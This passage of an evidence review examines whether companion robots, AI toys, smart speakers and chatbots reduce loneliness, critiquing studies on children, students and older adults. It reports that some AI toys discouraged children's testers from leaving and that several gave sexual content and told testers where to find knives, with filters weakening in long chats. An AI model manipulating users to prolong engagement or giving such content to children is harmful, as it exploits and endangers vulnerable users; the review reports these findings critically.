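Movement increased significantly only in the robot group. But that group started far below the others and finished only slightly above them. Averaged over the session, children with the robot moved least. They may have been shy at first, or the groups may have differed from the start.

The three specialists who ran the sessions saw no critical difference between how well the robot and the tablet engaged children. They thought both held attention longer than the plush bear, but preferred the bear for exhausted children, who didn't have to do anything with it.

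The increase in family talk may matter more for loneliness than anything the robot said. Relatives joined in without being invited, much as care-home residents started conversations over Paro. A toy that gets everyone playing may improve the hours when a child in hospital has parents at the bedside. But this is little evidence of how a robot would help when nobody is there, which is when Logan hopes robots could help. Huggable could not have kept a child company at those times, because it needed one specialist to operate it and had another in the room.

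### Other robots on children's wards

A second comparison with a tablet produced mixed results. Medical Xpress (2021) describes a conference report on Robin, a companion robot for children in hospital. Parents reported that their children's negative feelings fell by 75% after a visit from Robin but did not change after a visit by tablet. They also reported that positive feelings rose by 16% after the tablet visit but did not change after Robin's.

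Larger studies have tested robots that don't have a hidden operator talking through them. In *The pilot study of group robot intervention on pediatric inpatients* (2021), Tanaka, Makino and colleagues observed 127 chronically ill children in Tokyo during group sessions with aibo, the newer version of Sony's robot dog. About two-thirds of the children's expressions were positive, and about a quarter were negative or inappropriate. These results suggest that a robot will not please every child, but a living dog or a good board game might have done better or worse.

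Another Japanese hospital kept two LOVOT robots in its playroom from May 2024 to March 2025. For *Impact of a Social Robot on Hospitalized Children*, 110 caregivers and 32 staff rated how much things had changed since the robots arrived, from "much worse" to "much better". As in the ElliQ survey, the question makes it easy to credit the device, and the adults' ratings don't show what the children felt.

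### Do children think a robot is a friend?

Many children treat robots as if they had feelings. Children in the Boston trial hugged Huggable, offered it a pillow to rest on, asked it personal questions and invited it to come back and meet their families. Logan says that children of this age could "believe that he was there to provide comfort", and also points to their ability to suspend disbelief. A child who is pretending can stop, so she may be less hurt when the robot goes than a child who believes it cares about her. Watching a child offer a robot a pillow does not show whether she believes or is pretending.

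It is also unclear what the children were responding to. A skilled adult supplied Huggable's questions and jokes, so some of the children's affection may have been for that person's company, as in the Tokyo trial of BOCCO emo.

A robot also has to hold a child's interest for longer than a half-hour session to become a friend. Kevin Hommel, a psychologist at Cincinnati Children's Hospital, told MIT News in a comment on the Huggable trial that future research should examine whether children keep using such robots or the robots "lose their luster". *Exploring Children's Preferences for Taking Care of a Social Robot* (2022) similarly argues that features that work in a short session may not help a robot form a lasting relationship. It proposes giving children a robot to look after, for example by reading to it at bedtime. This is plausible because caring for a robot gives a child a reason to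 return to it after its tricks have become familiar, but the care could also become a chore.

The best evidence on whether children stay interested in a robot at home comes from *Understanding Factors that Shape Children's Long Term Engagement* (Cagiltay, White and colleagues, 2022). In the study, 14 families kept a robot reading companion for four weeks during the summer. The children, aged 10 to 12, read popular-science books to it, and it responded with facts and friendly remarks. How much they used it depended on their interests, their parents' involvement, and holidays, visitors and other activities.

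This dependence on family life could be a drawback for a lonely child. If parents have to keep a robot in use, it may work least well where they have little time, which is where a child might most want its company. Fourteen families are too few to settle this, and four weeks is short for a friendship. A bond can also end for commercial reasons, as it did for some children when the company behind the Moxie robot closed.

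### Autistic children and a robot called Kiwi

*Designing a Socially Assistive Robot for Long-Term In-Home Use* (2020) followed autistic children who had a robot called Kiwi at home. Kiwi was their partner in games, some of which they found difficult, so the study was closer to training than to a test of companionship. But the researchers also asked how each child's relationship with the robot changed.

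Seven of the eight children were positive about the robot Kiwi and comfortable with it. One girl called it a friend and thought it liked her too, even though she sometimes disliked the games. The eighth child rejected it, saying "No Kiwi". Another girl's feelings in the first two weeks did not predict how she felt later, which is a reason to distrust studies that end after a session or two.

Two parents reported changes at school. One girl, who had mostly talked to adults, wanted to tell other pupils about Kiwi. One boy had had no friends at school, and his parent said that he began talking more to other children as a direct result of the robot. If the parent is right, that was more valuable than the robot's own company. But there was no comparison group, so the changes may have come from a new teacher, a friendlier classmate or a few months of growing up.

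### Chatbots inside toys

Since Huggable, large language models have let companies sell toys that converse without a human operator. Some are small robots, while others are little more than a plush animal with a microphone, a speaker and an internet connection. CapRadio's *Study warns AI toys pose unacceptable risks to young children* (2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 1,004 American parents of children aged 8 or under. Forty-nine per cent had bought an AI toy or were considering one, but only 19% wanted it to act even somewhat as a companion.

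Many of the toys are nevertheless designed to be companions. They may tell children that they "love" them, remember earlier conversations and ask about the child's day, according to Education Week's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026). The US Public Interest Research Group (PIRG), a consumer organisation, tested four toys in 2025 and found that two sometimes discouraged testers from leaving when they said they had to go (PIRG report, quoted by FlowingData, 2025). A friend might occasionally do this too, but it is also a way to increase use of a product.

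PIRG's most alarming result in 2025 came from Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from FoloToy that discussed sex at length and told testers where to find knives and matches. In November 2026 PIRG published tests of seven toys, summarised in Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). Two of them, the GoLabs AI Panda and the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, gave sexually explicit answers and directions to dangerous objects. The panda listed ten places to look for knives. Alilo markets its bunny for children as young as 3.

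The filters in both toys became less reliable as conversations went on. This is a serious fault in a companion, which is meant for long conversations, and a parent who tries the toy for five minutes may not notice it.

PIRG's tests show what a toy can be led to say, but not how often it would say such things to a child. Common Sense Media (2026), a child-safety organisation, found that 27% of replies in tests of three toys (Grem, Bondu and Miko 3) were unsuitable for children. They included content about self-harm and drugs, risky advice and unsafe role play. Testers looking for failures raise subjects that most children seldom do, so the figure doesn't measure how often a child would hear an unsuitable reply. Even so, a toy for young children ought to do much better in such tests.

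### What happened when young children played with one

The University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* describes a study in which researchers filmed 14 children playing with Gabbo, a soft AI toy made by Curio, at London children's centres. The researchers then interviewed each child with a parent, using a drawing activity to help the children talk.

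Some children hugged and kissed Gabbo and told it they loved it. One suggested playing hide-and-seek together. Emily Goodacre, one of the researchers, cautioned that this might simply reflect a vivid imagination. The same might be true of the children who gave Huggable a pillow.

Gabbo responded poorly to children's feelings. When a five-year-old said "I love you", it replied with a reminder to "ensure interactions adhere to the guidelines provided". When a three-year-old said "I'm sad", it misheard and said it was "a happy little bot". It sometimes mistook a parent's voice for the child's and did not respond to interruptions, and several children became frustrated because they thought it was not listening. It also handled pretend play badly. When offered an imaginary present, it said it could not open the present and changed the subject.

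Gabbo misheard a sad child and replied cheerfully, which may have suggested that the sadness did not matter. A plush bear would not have understood the child either, but it would not have answered. Goodacre worries that children will confide in a toy instead of an adult and get comfort from neither. The study was too small and brief to show whether this happens at home, since the children were meeting the toy for the first time. Better speech recognition could fix the mishearing, but it is less clear that it would help a toy detect when a child needs a parent.

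### How makers, shops and lawmakers responded

Kumma's history suggests that companies can make these toys safer when they have to. *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* reports that OpenAI suspended FoloToy for breaking its rules after the 2025 tests, and that FoloToy stopped selling the bear for a time. In PIRG's 2026 tests, Kumma cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones. Alilo's bunny failed again, although the company had promised a "rigorous and detailed review" after it failed in 2025.

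Privacy is another weak point. PIRG found that two toys, Curio's Grok rocket and the Ropet Kamomo robotic pet, listened to nearby conversations whenever they were on. The Ropet also took photographs unexpectedly, even in a mode that its maker says prevents this. In KTVU's *Experts warn against AI toys for kids*, Curio said that it gets parents' consent before processing data, keeps transcripts for only 90 days and lets parents delete them.

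Belsky (2026) reports in *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* that Amazon, Walmart and Macy's removed the toys that PIRG had flagged. More than 155 child-safety groups and experts then asked Amazon and eBay to suspend sales of all chatbot toys for under-16s until independent tests show that they are safe. Daily Voice reports that the group had found over 50 AI toys on Amazon's American site, many promoted for children as young as 3 in listings with an age setting of 16 to 18. Neither Amazon nor eBay promised to stop selling the toys.

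New York went further on 24 November 2026, when the governor's office announced a five-year ban on making, distributing or selling toys with built-in AI chatbots, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day for each violation. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans AI Chatbot Toys for Five Years* (2026) notes that the law takes effect 90 days after signing, too late for Christmas. The ban covers talking dolls, stuffed animals and robots that converse over the internet. A robot such as LOVOT, which does not hold conversations, seems to fall outside it.

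The New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes’ Moratorium on AI Chatbot Toys Passes State Senate* says a state task force is to study the toys during the ban. Because of the ban, the task force may have to look outside New York for families who use them. California plans to pause sales of chatbot toys for under-16s from 1 January, according to *Cute Companions or Hidden Hazards?* (2026) on the toy blog toynews-online.biz. In June, Pluribus News' *New York passes 5-year ban on AI toys* (2026) also reported a federal bill and a failed Maryland bill.

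### Could AI toys still be good company?

Most of the parents and educators in the Cambridge study thought that AI toys could help children learn to communicate. A toy that answers gives a child practice in asking questions and taking turns, and the child can talk about a favourite subject for as long as they like. Makers also sell the toys as an alternative to screens. Kumma's improvement weakens the argument that language models can never be made fit for children. A toy might also help a child who finds people difficult to start talking to them, as Kiwi seems to have done for two of its users.

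Critics mainly object that AI toys invite false trust and displace time with people, as Rachel Franz of Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, argues in OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025). This objection would remain even if every reply were appropriate for children. Brookings' *Why AI toys shouldn't make the list this holiday season* (2026) adds that a good toy is "90% kid and 10% toy". Children invent an ordinary bear's personality, but an AI bear comes with its own and does much of the talking.

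Gabbo's failure with the imaginary gift supports the Brookings argument about play. The claim about displaced human contact is still a guess. In the Huggable trial, families talked more around a robot than around a plush bear, but that was one supervised session with relatives in the room. A talking toy might have the opposite effect on a child alone in a bedroom. The Cambridge researchers' advice to keep AI toys in shared family spaces makes sense either way, because parents can then join in and notice when a child says "I'm sad".

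### Age and setting

The case for caution is strongest for children under about six. They are the least able to tell a program from a person, and Gabbo served them poorly. Common Sense Media's *AI in the Toy Box* recommends against AI toys for children aged 5 and under and advises caution from 6 to 12. The Cambridge researchers recommend clearer rules and safety labels instead of an age limit. Results were better when a trained adult chose the robot's words, as with Huggable, which worked best with talkative children aged 5 to 8 who felt well enough to play. Children aged 10 to 12 can enjoy reading with a robot at home for some weeks, if their family's routine allows it. There is even less evidence on teenagers.

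No trial seems to have given lonely children a robot for several months and measured their loneliness before and after. No one has shown that a talking toy is better company than the same toy with its voice switched off, or than the same chatbot on a tablet. Researchers would also need to record how much time the children spent with friends and family, because a child could feel less lonely with a robot while seeing less of other people.

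## Do students and working-age adults get companionship from a robot?

Some do, in a modest way. Students who lived with a small robot for a week often liked having it beside them while they worked. There is little evidence that robots make students or working-age adults less lonely. Researchers have studied companionship less in this group than in older people or children, and they have relied heavily on university students, who are easy to recruit. *Exploring LLM-powered multi-session human-robot interactions with university students* (2025) is a recent example. Most studies are short and measure mood or well-being instead of loneliness. Their results may not apply to a 45-year-old who works from home and has few friends nearby.

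### A week with a robot on the desk

In *Reflecting, Evoking, and Reshaping Connection*, Li and Xu (2026) lent a robot called Eilik to 20 American students aged 18 to 25. Eilik is about five inches tall, with two arms and a screen for a face. It speaks only a few short phrases, but it reacts to touch and acts out scenes by itself, such as making coffee or getting pinched by a crab. The students wrote about it in an online diary on days two, four and six, and Li and Xu interviewed them at the end of the week.

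Students mostly used Eilik as a distraction while they worked at their desks. One described it as "somebody in the room with her", and another found its lifelike manner comforting when she was lonely. Several liked that it made no social demands. They could vent without hurting anyone, and one woman was glad she didn't have to make herself "presentable". Another felt a "motherly instinct" when Eilik looked frustrated, although she knew the expression was artificial.

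The robot also prompted contact with other people, as Paro did in care homes. Many students showed it to friends or relatives. One took it to a community dinner, where people came over to ask what it could do. Another student and her friend renamed it "Rick" because, with its arms raised, it looked like someone they knew. This benefit probably depends on novelty, since friends who have already seen the robot have less reason to come and look.

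Students missed four things they got from human companions: shared experiences, emotional and practical support, effort from both sides, and unpredictability. Eilik did not remember how they had treated it. One student complained that it was "a blank slate" after every restart, however much affection it had received. Most students lost interest as its reactions became predictable, and a few forgot it was there.

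Some of these faults are specific to Eilik. A robot with a large language model could remember earlier conversations, help with an assignment and say something unexpected. A friend's effort would be harder to replace. One student found human company more rewarding because people make "a conscious decision" to spend time with you, and a better memory would not enable a robot to make that decision.

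Li and Xu use these accounts to revise researcher Karen Rook's older definition of companionship as leisure and other activities that people share mainly for enjoyment. They tentatively redefine it as sharing a moment that draws meaning from the partners' past together and possible future relationship. In their definition, companionship also involves mutual support, has emotional and practical benefits, and can affect a person's other relationships.

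Li and Xu intend this definition to cover machines as well as people, but Eilik barely meets it. The robot had no real history with its users and could not support them as a friend would, yet some found it good company. The definition describes what the students wanted from friends better than it describes what they got from the robot. Li and Xu also discuss a more modest idea, companionship without friendship, which fits Eilik better.

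The diaries and interviews are good evidence that a simple robot can provide this limited kind of company, but with only 20 volunteers, they don't reliably show how common the experience is. Li and Xu did not measure loneliness before and after the week, so it is unclear whether the comfort some students described made them less lonely.

### Five weeks of conversation with Pepper

The most relevant evidence on working-age adults comes from Laban, Kappas and colleagues (2023), in *Building Long-Term Human–Robot Relationships*. They recruited 39 people in Great Britain aged 18 to 60. Just over half worked full-time, and only one lived alone. Twice a week for five weeks, each participant talked over Zoom for about five to ten minutes with Pepper, the humanoid robot from the CARESSES trial. In each session, Pepper asked three questions about everyday matters such as work, money or friends.

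In this Wizard of Oz study, an experimenter pressed keys to choose Pepper's replies from a script, and participants learned this only afterwards. The replies were simple, such as "I see" or "I am sorry to hear that".

Participants told Pepper more as the weeks went by, with the average answer growing from about 46 words in the first session to about 90 in the tenth, according to the researchers' statistical model. They also came to see Pepper as warmer and more comforting. The increase in self-disclosure is the study's strongest result because it comes from recordings rather than questionnaires, and a novelty effect would have made answers shorter over time. However, participants may have given longer answers because they had grown used to the format, not because they felt closer to the robot.

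Mood was about 0.4 points higher after a conversation than before it, on a scale from 1 to 7. Participants also answered eight UCLA questions about their loneliness over the previous three days, again on a scale from 1 to 7. Their average score fell by about 0.05 points per session, or half a point over the whole study (95% confidence interval roughly 0.2 to 0.8). That is about 0.4 standard deviations, a little less than the before-and-after fall of 0.48 that Satake and colleagues found in older people who used robots.

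Without a comparison group, we cannot tell how much of this fall was due to Pepper. Laban and colleagues argue that each participant served as their own control. This removes fixed differences between people but does not account for other changes over the five weeks. The study took place at the height of the Covid-19 pandemic, when loneliness could have changed for reasons unrelated to the robot. Having regular appointments or talking about their lives might also have helped participants. A group that answered the same questions aloud to a recorder would have shown whether Pepper added anything. Regression to the mean is less of a concern here than in many studies, because the researchers did not select people for being lonely.

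The study randomly assigned participants to two groups, but both talked to Pepper. Pepper asked one group general questions and the other group versions of those questions about life in the pandemic. During the sessions, the pandemic group scored about 0.8 points higher on loneliness, a bigger difference than the fall in loneliness over the whole study. Laban and colleagues conclude that a robot's choice of subject can make people feel lonelier. This is plausible, but the result was only just significant (p = 0.046), and the analysis excluded the scores from before the first session instead of adjusting for them, so the pandemic group may have been lonelier from the start.

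Participants saw Pepper only on a screen, so the study is weak evidence about physical embodiment. Laban and colleagues suggest that Pepper's body may explain why people warmed to it over time, whereas users of the chatbot Mitsuku lost interest in an earlier study. But either the scripted questions or the hidden operator who chose Pepper's replies could also explain the difference.

In his doctoral thesis, *Social Robots as Communication Partners to Support Emotional Well-Being* (2023), Laban repeated the study with informal caregivers, people who look after someone close to them. They too reported less loneliness and stress over time. In its record for *Building Long-Term Human–Robot Relationships*, FORRT's atlas of repeat studies lists the published version of the caregiver study as a successful replication. The repeat makes it less likely that the fall in loneliness was a fluke, but it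 is much weaker evidence that the robot caused the fall, because it again measured changes over time among people who all talked to Pepper.

### Jibo as a coach in student rooms

Several research teams have used robots as well-being coaches, which give people exercises to improve their outlook. In *A Robotic Positive Psychology Coach to Improve College Students' Wellbeing*, Jeong, Alghowinem and colleagues (2020) put Jibo robots in the rooms of students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Jibo is a tabletop robot that turns to face people, chats, tells jokes and gives weather forecasts. It also led seven sessions of three to six minutes each, with exercises such as listing three good events or writing a letter of thanks.

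Thirty-five of the 42 enrolled students finished the study. Their well-being, mood and readiness to change their habits all improved significantly. Average well-being rose from 21.3 to 26.0, a gain of about 1.8 times the standard deviation of the starting scores. Such a big and lasting effect from less than an hour of exercises is hard to believe. The exercises taught students to notice their strengths and feel grateful, so they may have answered the later questions about things like self-acceptance and purpose more positively because those ideas were fresh in their minds.

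The study had no comparison group, so the exercises might have worked as well on paper. Writing a letter of thanks also means thinking about another person, which could improve someone's mood whether or not a robot suggests the letter. A later paper on the project, *Deploying a robotic positive psychology coach to improve college students’ psychological well-being* (2022), more cautiously describes it as a feasibility study.

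The evidence about companionship is more modest but more credible. In interviews, students said they appreciated the robot's company but worried about privacy. On a questionnaire about their working relationship with Jibo, they rated their bond with it (3.8) higher than their agreement with it on goals (3.4) or tasks (3.1), which suggests they liked the robot somewhat more than its coaching. But although the researchers had asked them to use it every day, they took an average of 12 days to complete the seven sessions.

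Jeong and colleagues later compared a robot in three roles: assistant, coach and companion. *VITA* (2023), a paper about another robot coach, reports that the companion was best at building a therapeutic alliance, a good working relationship like the one between a patient and a therapist. The comparison is useful because it varied the robot's role rather than testing a robot against nothing. It suggests that people respond to companionable behaviour as well as to a body, and a chatbot could copy at least some of that behaviour. However, a stronger alliance does not show that the students became less lonely.

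Evidence from workplaces is scarce. *VITA* describes a four-week study in which employees of a technology company did positive psychology exercises with one of two robots. The robot's form seemed to affect employees' impressions of it, but this finding is not about companionship.

### A robot with a faster voice

Many talking robots respond slowly because they work in stages. One program turns speech into text, another writes a reply, and a third reads the reply aloud. An end-to-end speech model shortens the pauses by turning incoming sound directly into a spoken reply. In *Personalized Socially Assistive Robots*, Fu, Shi and colleagues (2025) connected one of these models, OpenAI's GPT-4o-realtime, to Blossom, a small robot made of wool and 3D-printed parts. Eleven students each spent about 15 minutes talking to it about their achievements and things they were grateful for.

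The students felt comfortable sharing their emotions, rating this 6.1 out of 7 on average. They also found the turn-taking natural (5.5), although they had to hold down a mouse button while they spoke, which prevented the interruptions common in conversations with robots. They gave lower ratings to how well the robot's movements matched the conversation and how well its tone adapted to theirs (both 4.8, not significantly above the neutral score of 4). One said, "I felt like it heard me, but I didn't feel understood." Another wanted the voice to sound more like a friend than a counsellor. Students also noticed that the robot's nodding was repetitive. Newer speech models may have fixed some of these problems, but they would not fix the nodding.

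Gratitude and life satisfaction both rose significantly after the session. Life satisfaction went from 4.2 to 4.9 on a seven-point scale, but Fu and colleagues consider a substantial change unrealistic after so little time and suspect a novelty effect. The result is a reason for caution about the Jibo study, because it shows how easily a questionnaire score can rise after a pleasant and unusual experience. Fu and colleagues' study had no comparison group, although the same laboratory had previously tested a robot against a chatbot with students. The study shows that a robot can hold a comfortable conversation for a quarter of an hour, but it was too short to show whether anyone would want the robot's company for a month.

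### Does loneliness change how people see a robot?

Lonely people, the obvious users of companion robots, may see them differently than other people do. In *How do Lonely, Young Adults Perceive Interactive Technologies With Varying Human-Likeness?*, Horstmann and Boußard (2024) review earlier research suggesting that momentary (state) loneliness makes robots appear more human and friendlier, while lasting (general) loneliness makes people judge them less favourably.

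Both patterns have plausible explanations. People who feel lonely at the moment want company and may be more alert to anything that resembles it, such as a robot's gaze. Social technology may be less satisfying for someone who has been lonely for years, and a disappointing conversation with a machine could make the lack of company more obvious.

The evidence about state loneliness is suggestive. *Opening Up to Social Robots* (2023), a second analysis of the Pepper data, describes two small studies that used photographs. In one, with 34 people, lonelier participants saw a robot called FloBi as more human. In the other, with 138 people, those who felt lonelier because of the pandemic were more willing to confide in Nao. These reactions may not last through a real conversation, in which a robot can give dull answers or misunderstand people. Horstmann and Boußard also cite an experiment that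 deliberately made people feel lonely before they judged a robot, a stronger design because it can show that loneliness caused the difference in their judgments.

Horstmann and Boußard's own experiment provides only weak support for either pattern. They had 101 adults aged 18 to 35, mostly students, talk to either a Nao robot or Alexa for about ten minutes. State loneliness did not predict how participants rated the device. But hardly anyone felt lonely (the average was 1.7 on a scale from 1 to 5), so there was little chance of finding an effect. The researchers measured state loneliness only after the conversation, so they could not test their suggestion that talking to the device had already reduced it.

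People who were lonelier in general rated the devices as slightly less sociable, but the result just missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). Loneliness was not significantly linked to ratings of competence or overall quality. If the link with sociability is real, someone who scored two points higher on the seven-point loneliness scale would rate the device's sociability only about a third of a point lower on a five-point scale. The study included too few severely lonely people to show whether they would react more strongly.

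If general loneliness puts people off robots, studies of mildly lonely volunteers could overestimate how much robots help those who most need company. However, people may still use a robot they think poorly of. In *Opening Up to Social Robots*, participants said more to Pepper when they were lonelier, more stressed or in a lower mood. That analysis measured loneliness over three days, which is closer to state loneliness than to general loneliness, and it could not show that loneliness made them talk more. It does suggest that researchers should record what lonely people do with a robot as well as what they think of it.

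## How well do voice assistants and chatbots relieve loneliness?

A short conversation with a companion chatbot can make people feel less lonely, but the results over several weeks are much weaker. In two randomised trials, chatbots did no better than a one-sentence journal or word games, and in the largest trial, daily personal chats left people lonelier. Two studies of students had more encouraging results. Older people living alone became slightly less lonely after getting an Amazon Echo, but the study had no control group, and the biggest improvement came with a model that could make video calls. None of these studies included a robot, but they provide a rough baseline for judging robots.

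### Living alone with Alexa

The most relevant smart-speaker studies come from the University of Nebraska. In *Reducing Loneliness Among Aging Adults*, Jones, Hanus and colleagues (2021) gave an Echo smart speaker, which runs Alexa, to 16 people aged 77 to 96 who lived alone in a housing complex for older people. For the first four weeks, participants had to speak to Alexa at least five times a day, choosing from a list of 100 commands, and they averaged 18 interactions a day. For the next four weeks there was no minimum, and they averaged ten.

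In the study by Jones and colleagues, average loneliness fell from 2.22 to 1.99 on a 1-to-5 scale in the first four weeks. That is about 0.55 standard deviations, slightly more than the before-and-after fall of 0.48 that Satake and colleagues found in studies of robots. But without a comparison group, Jones and colleagues could not rule out regression to the mean or the effect of their own visits and reminders. They also did not measure loneliness again at eight weeks, so it is unclear whether the improvement lasted.

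Loneliness fell more among people who often greeted Alexa with phrases such as "Good morning" or "Alexa, I'm home". Jones and colleagues suggest that treating the speaker like a person may be part of how it helps. However, the participants who were loneliest at the start also greeted it most, and regression to the mean would tend to produce the largest falls in that group anyway. The analysis also used six predictors for only 16 people, which makes chance findings likely.

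Yan, Johnson and Jones (2024), in *The Impact of Interaction Time and Verbal Engagement with Personal Voice Assistants*, reported a similar fall in loneliness among 15 people. These were probably the same participants, since the procedure, age range and average age (85.2) were the same and the loneliness scores were almost identical. The paper should therefore not count as further evidence that Alexa relieves loneliness.

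Yan and colleagues found that loneliness fell further among people who spent more time with Alexa (a correlation of 0.46), but not among those who spoke more words to it. This may be because long spells of music helped more than talking did. The correlation is shaky, though, because it was significant in a one-sided test, which checks for an effect only in the predicted direction, but would not have been in the usual two-sided test.

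### When the company is a relative on a screen

*Reducing Loneliness and Improving Social Support among Older Adults* (Jones, Yan and colleagues, 2024) describes a three-month study of 34 people aged 50 to 98, all living alone. Eighteen had an audio-only Echo Dot, and 16 had an Echo Show, which also has a screen. The researchers asked participants to use Alexa for at least half an hour a day, following a routine of greetings, jokes, riddles, music, meditation, a guessing game and calls to people they already knew.

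The average answer on the 20-item UCLA loneliness scale fell from 1.85 to 1.65, or from 37 to 33 in total score, a drop of about 0.33 standard deviations. People who had the BOCCO emo robot in the Tokyo trial had a similar drop of 3.8 points. But everyone in this study had an Echo, so there was no comparison group, as there was in Tokyo, to show how much loneliness changed without the device. People may have been getting less lonely anyway, because the study took place just after many American towns had relaxed their Covid-19 restrictions.

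The participants were not especially lonely at the start. Their average score of 37 was about the same as that of people with partners in the lockdown survey, so they had less room to improve than very lonely people would.

Loneliness fell much further with the Echo Show, a video model, than with the audio model. The median fall was 0.45 compared with 0.15, or 9 points compared with 3 on the full scale. Jones and colleagues suggest that older people take in information better when they can see as well as hear it, and that facial expressions and body language make a video device feel more like company. But Alexa has no face, so any expressions on the screen were probably those of friends and relatives whom participants called.

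In one such call, a man in the study rang his niece, whom he had not seen for a long time, and reached her while she was out on her combine harvester. "His face lit up," Jones told the science writer Hayley Bennett (Bennett, 2026, *The groundbreaking new research revealing what drives loneliness*). The Echo connected him with someone he loved, which is different from keeping him company itself.

Participants' sense of having people to rely on also rose more with the video model, which fits the idea that calls helped. But no group had a screen without calls, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from the calls. The researchers also gave everyone in the same housing complex the same model, so a livelier social life in one complex that season could have looked like an effect of the screen.

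The Echo Dot is the fairer comparison for a robot that is itself meant to provide company. Its users could still make voice calls, so even the 3-point fall in their loneliness scores may be partly due to contact with other people.

### A useful tool that cannot keep talking

Interviews suggest why a smart speaker may do little for loneliness by itself. Tang, Suzuki and colleagues (2026), in *I Want to Continue the Conversation, But She's Gone*, gave Echo Dots to 13 older people living alone, 12 of them women, and interviewed them after eight weeks. Eleven came to rely on the speaker for everyday tasks such as setting alarms, checking the weather and making shopping lists. Some also valued turning on a light by voice, because it made a fall in the dark less likely. But the Echo Dot could only answer requests, not keep a conversation going, and participants largely rejected the idea that it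 was a remedy for loneliness.

Others have found more company in a smart speaker. *Like another human being in the room* takes its title from Jack, a 92-year-old widower who had recently moved into supported accommodation. He was lonely for most of the day, especially after dinner, when the other residents went to their rooms. After eight weeks with a speaker, which he used for music, the radio, games and help with crosswords, he said that it kept him company and that he felt less lonely. His account is believable, but he was also getting used to a new home and to life without his wife, and either could have changed how lonely he felt.

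A voice assistant with a large language model could hold the longer conversations that Tang's participants missed, but very little evidence exists on whether this would make older people less lonely. *Interventions against loneliness and social isolation in older adults*, a systematic review, lists only one study of AI-based programmes other than robots, which used an Echo. The evidence on open-ended conversation comes mainly from studies of chatbots, mostly with younger people.

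### Fifteen minutes with a companion chatbot

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues, provides the best evidence of short-term relief. The researchers tested companion chatbots, which are designed for friendly or emotional conversation. People felt less lonely after the chats, which lasted about 15 minutes according to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school magazine. Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), an account of a seminar De Freitas gave, reports that participants had underestimated how much a chat would help.

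In a later review, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas (2026) reports that a companion chatbot relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube, writing a journal or talking to a task-focused AI assistant, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. These comparisons make the evidence more convincing than a before-and-after result alone would be. Journalling and YouTube also take up time and distract people, so the chatbot's advantage is unlikely to come from distraction alone.

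De Freitas and colleagues attribute the relief from loneliness mainly to "feeling heard", the sense that someone has listened to you and understood. They compared unhelpful, helpful and empathetic versions of a chatbot, and found that feeling heard explained the relief better than the chatbot's conversational skill did. This explanation is plausible but harder to prove than the relief itself, because researchers can choose which chatbot a person talks to but not whether the person feels heard. Someone whose mood has improved may also remember the conversation more favorably.

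The size of the benefit is uncertain. In one experiment, 23% of the chatbot group dropped out, compared with 14% of the control group. If people who found the chatbot dull were more likely to leave, the results would overstate its benefit. The researchers checked their result by comparing people of similar backgrounds in the two groups, but people of the same age and sex can still differ in how much they like chatbots. People who sent more messages also felt more relief, but this result was barely significant (p = 0.046), and people may write more when a conversation is going well.

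When people used a chatbot daily for a week, they felt less lonely after each session, but the relief did not build up from day to day. This suggests that a chatbot eases loneliness in the moment but may do little to change how lonely people feel in general.

### Two weeks with a chatbot, a stranger or a journal

In *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) studied 296 students in their first term at university. Every day for two weeks, one group texted a randomly chosen fellow first-year student, another chatted with Sam, an AI chatbot designed to behave like an ideal supportive friend, and the rest wrote one sentence in a journal. Only the students who texted another person became less lonely. Chatting with Sam reduced loneliness no more than writing in the journal did, even though the journal was a minimal comparison task.

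Chatting with Sam did leave students in a less negative mood than writing in the journal, according to UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*. Sam also expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students were more likely to show empathy in return when texting a person. Li suggests that people need to give support as well as receive it before they feel that they matter to someone.

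The results fit Li's explanation, but the trial did not test it. A fellow student differs from a chatbot in many other ways, and might become a friend or introduce you to others. If being needed does matter, robots that invite care, such as LOVOT, may offer a benefit that Sam did not.

De Freitas raises two objections to the trial. The human pairs had met briefly in person before they started texting, and it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. The meeting may well have given the human pairs an advantage, but it cannot explain why Sam did no better than a journal. A poor memory could explain that, since it is hard to feel understood by someone who forgets what you said yesterday. This is a good reason to repeat the trial with a chatbot that clearly remembers earlier conversations.

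Elizabeth Dunn, the senior researcher, also cautions that university students have many chances to meet people. She thinks AI companions could be more valuable to people who are more isolated, such as some older adults.

### Replika against word games

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) reached a similar result without involving human partners. They paid 183 adults, with an average age of 34, to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or playing word games. The games were a good active control because they took the same time and used language but offered no company. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in the quality of their social lives.

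An average of no effect could hide benefits for some people and harm for others. People who wanted company more at the start tended to see Replika as more humanlike, and those who did said it had more influence on their relationships with friends and family. The main measure of influence counted helpful and harmful effects alike, so this does not show that Replika was good for the people who most wanted company. The measure also relied on participants' own judgement of what Replika had changed.

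### A large French trial with a worse result

In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days. A control group carried on as usual. The trial had 12,365 participants, according to Osmonbekov, far more than any other trial of chatbots and loneliness described here.

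The people who chatted became lonelier than the control group. They were also less satisfied with their lives, felt more depressed, ate more dinners alone and spent less time in person with friends and family. Yet they rated the conversations as pleasant, another example of people liking a device that did not make them less lonely.

A statistically significant rise in loneliness in this trial could be too small for most people to notice, so the result does not mean that chatbots do great harm. The trial's registration, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), calculates that 8,000 people would be enough to detect a difference of 0.06 standard deviations, less than a third of what researchers call a small effect.

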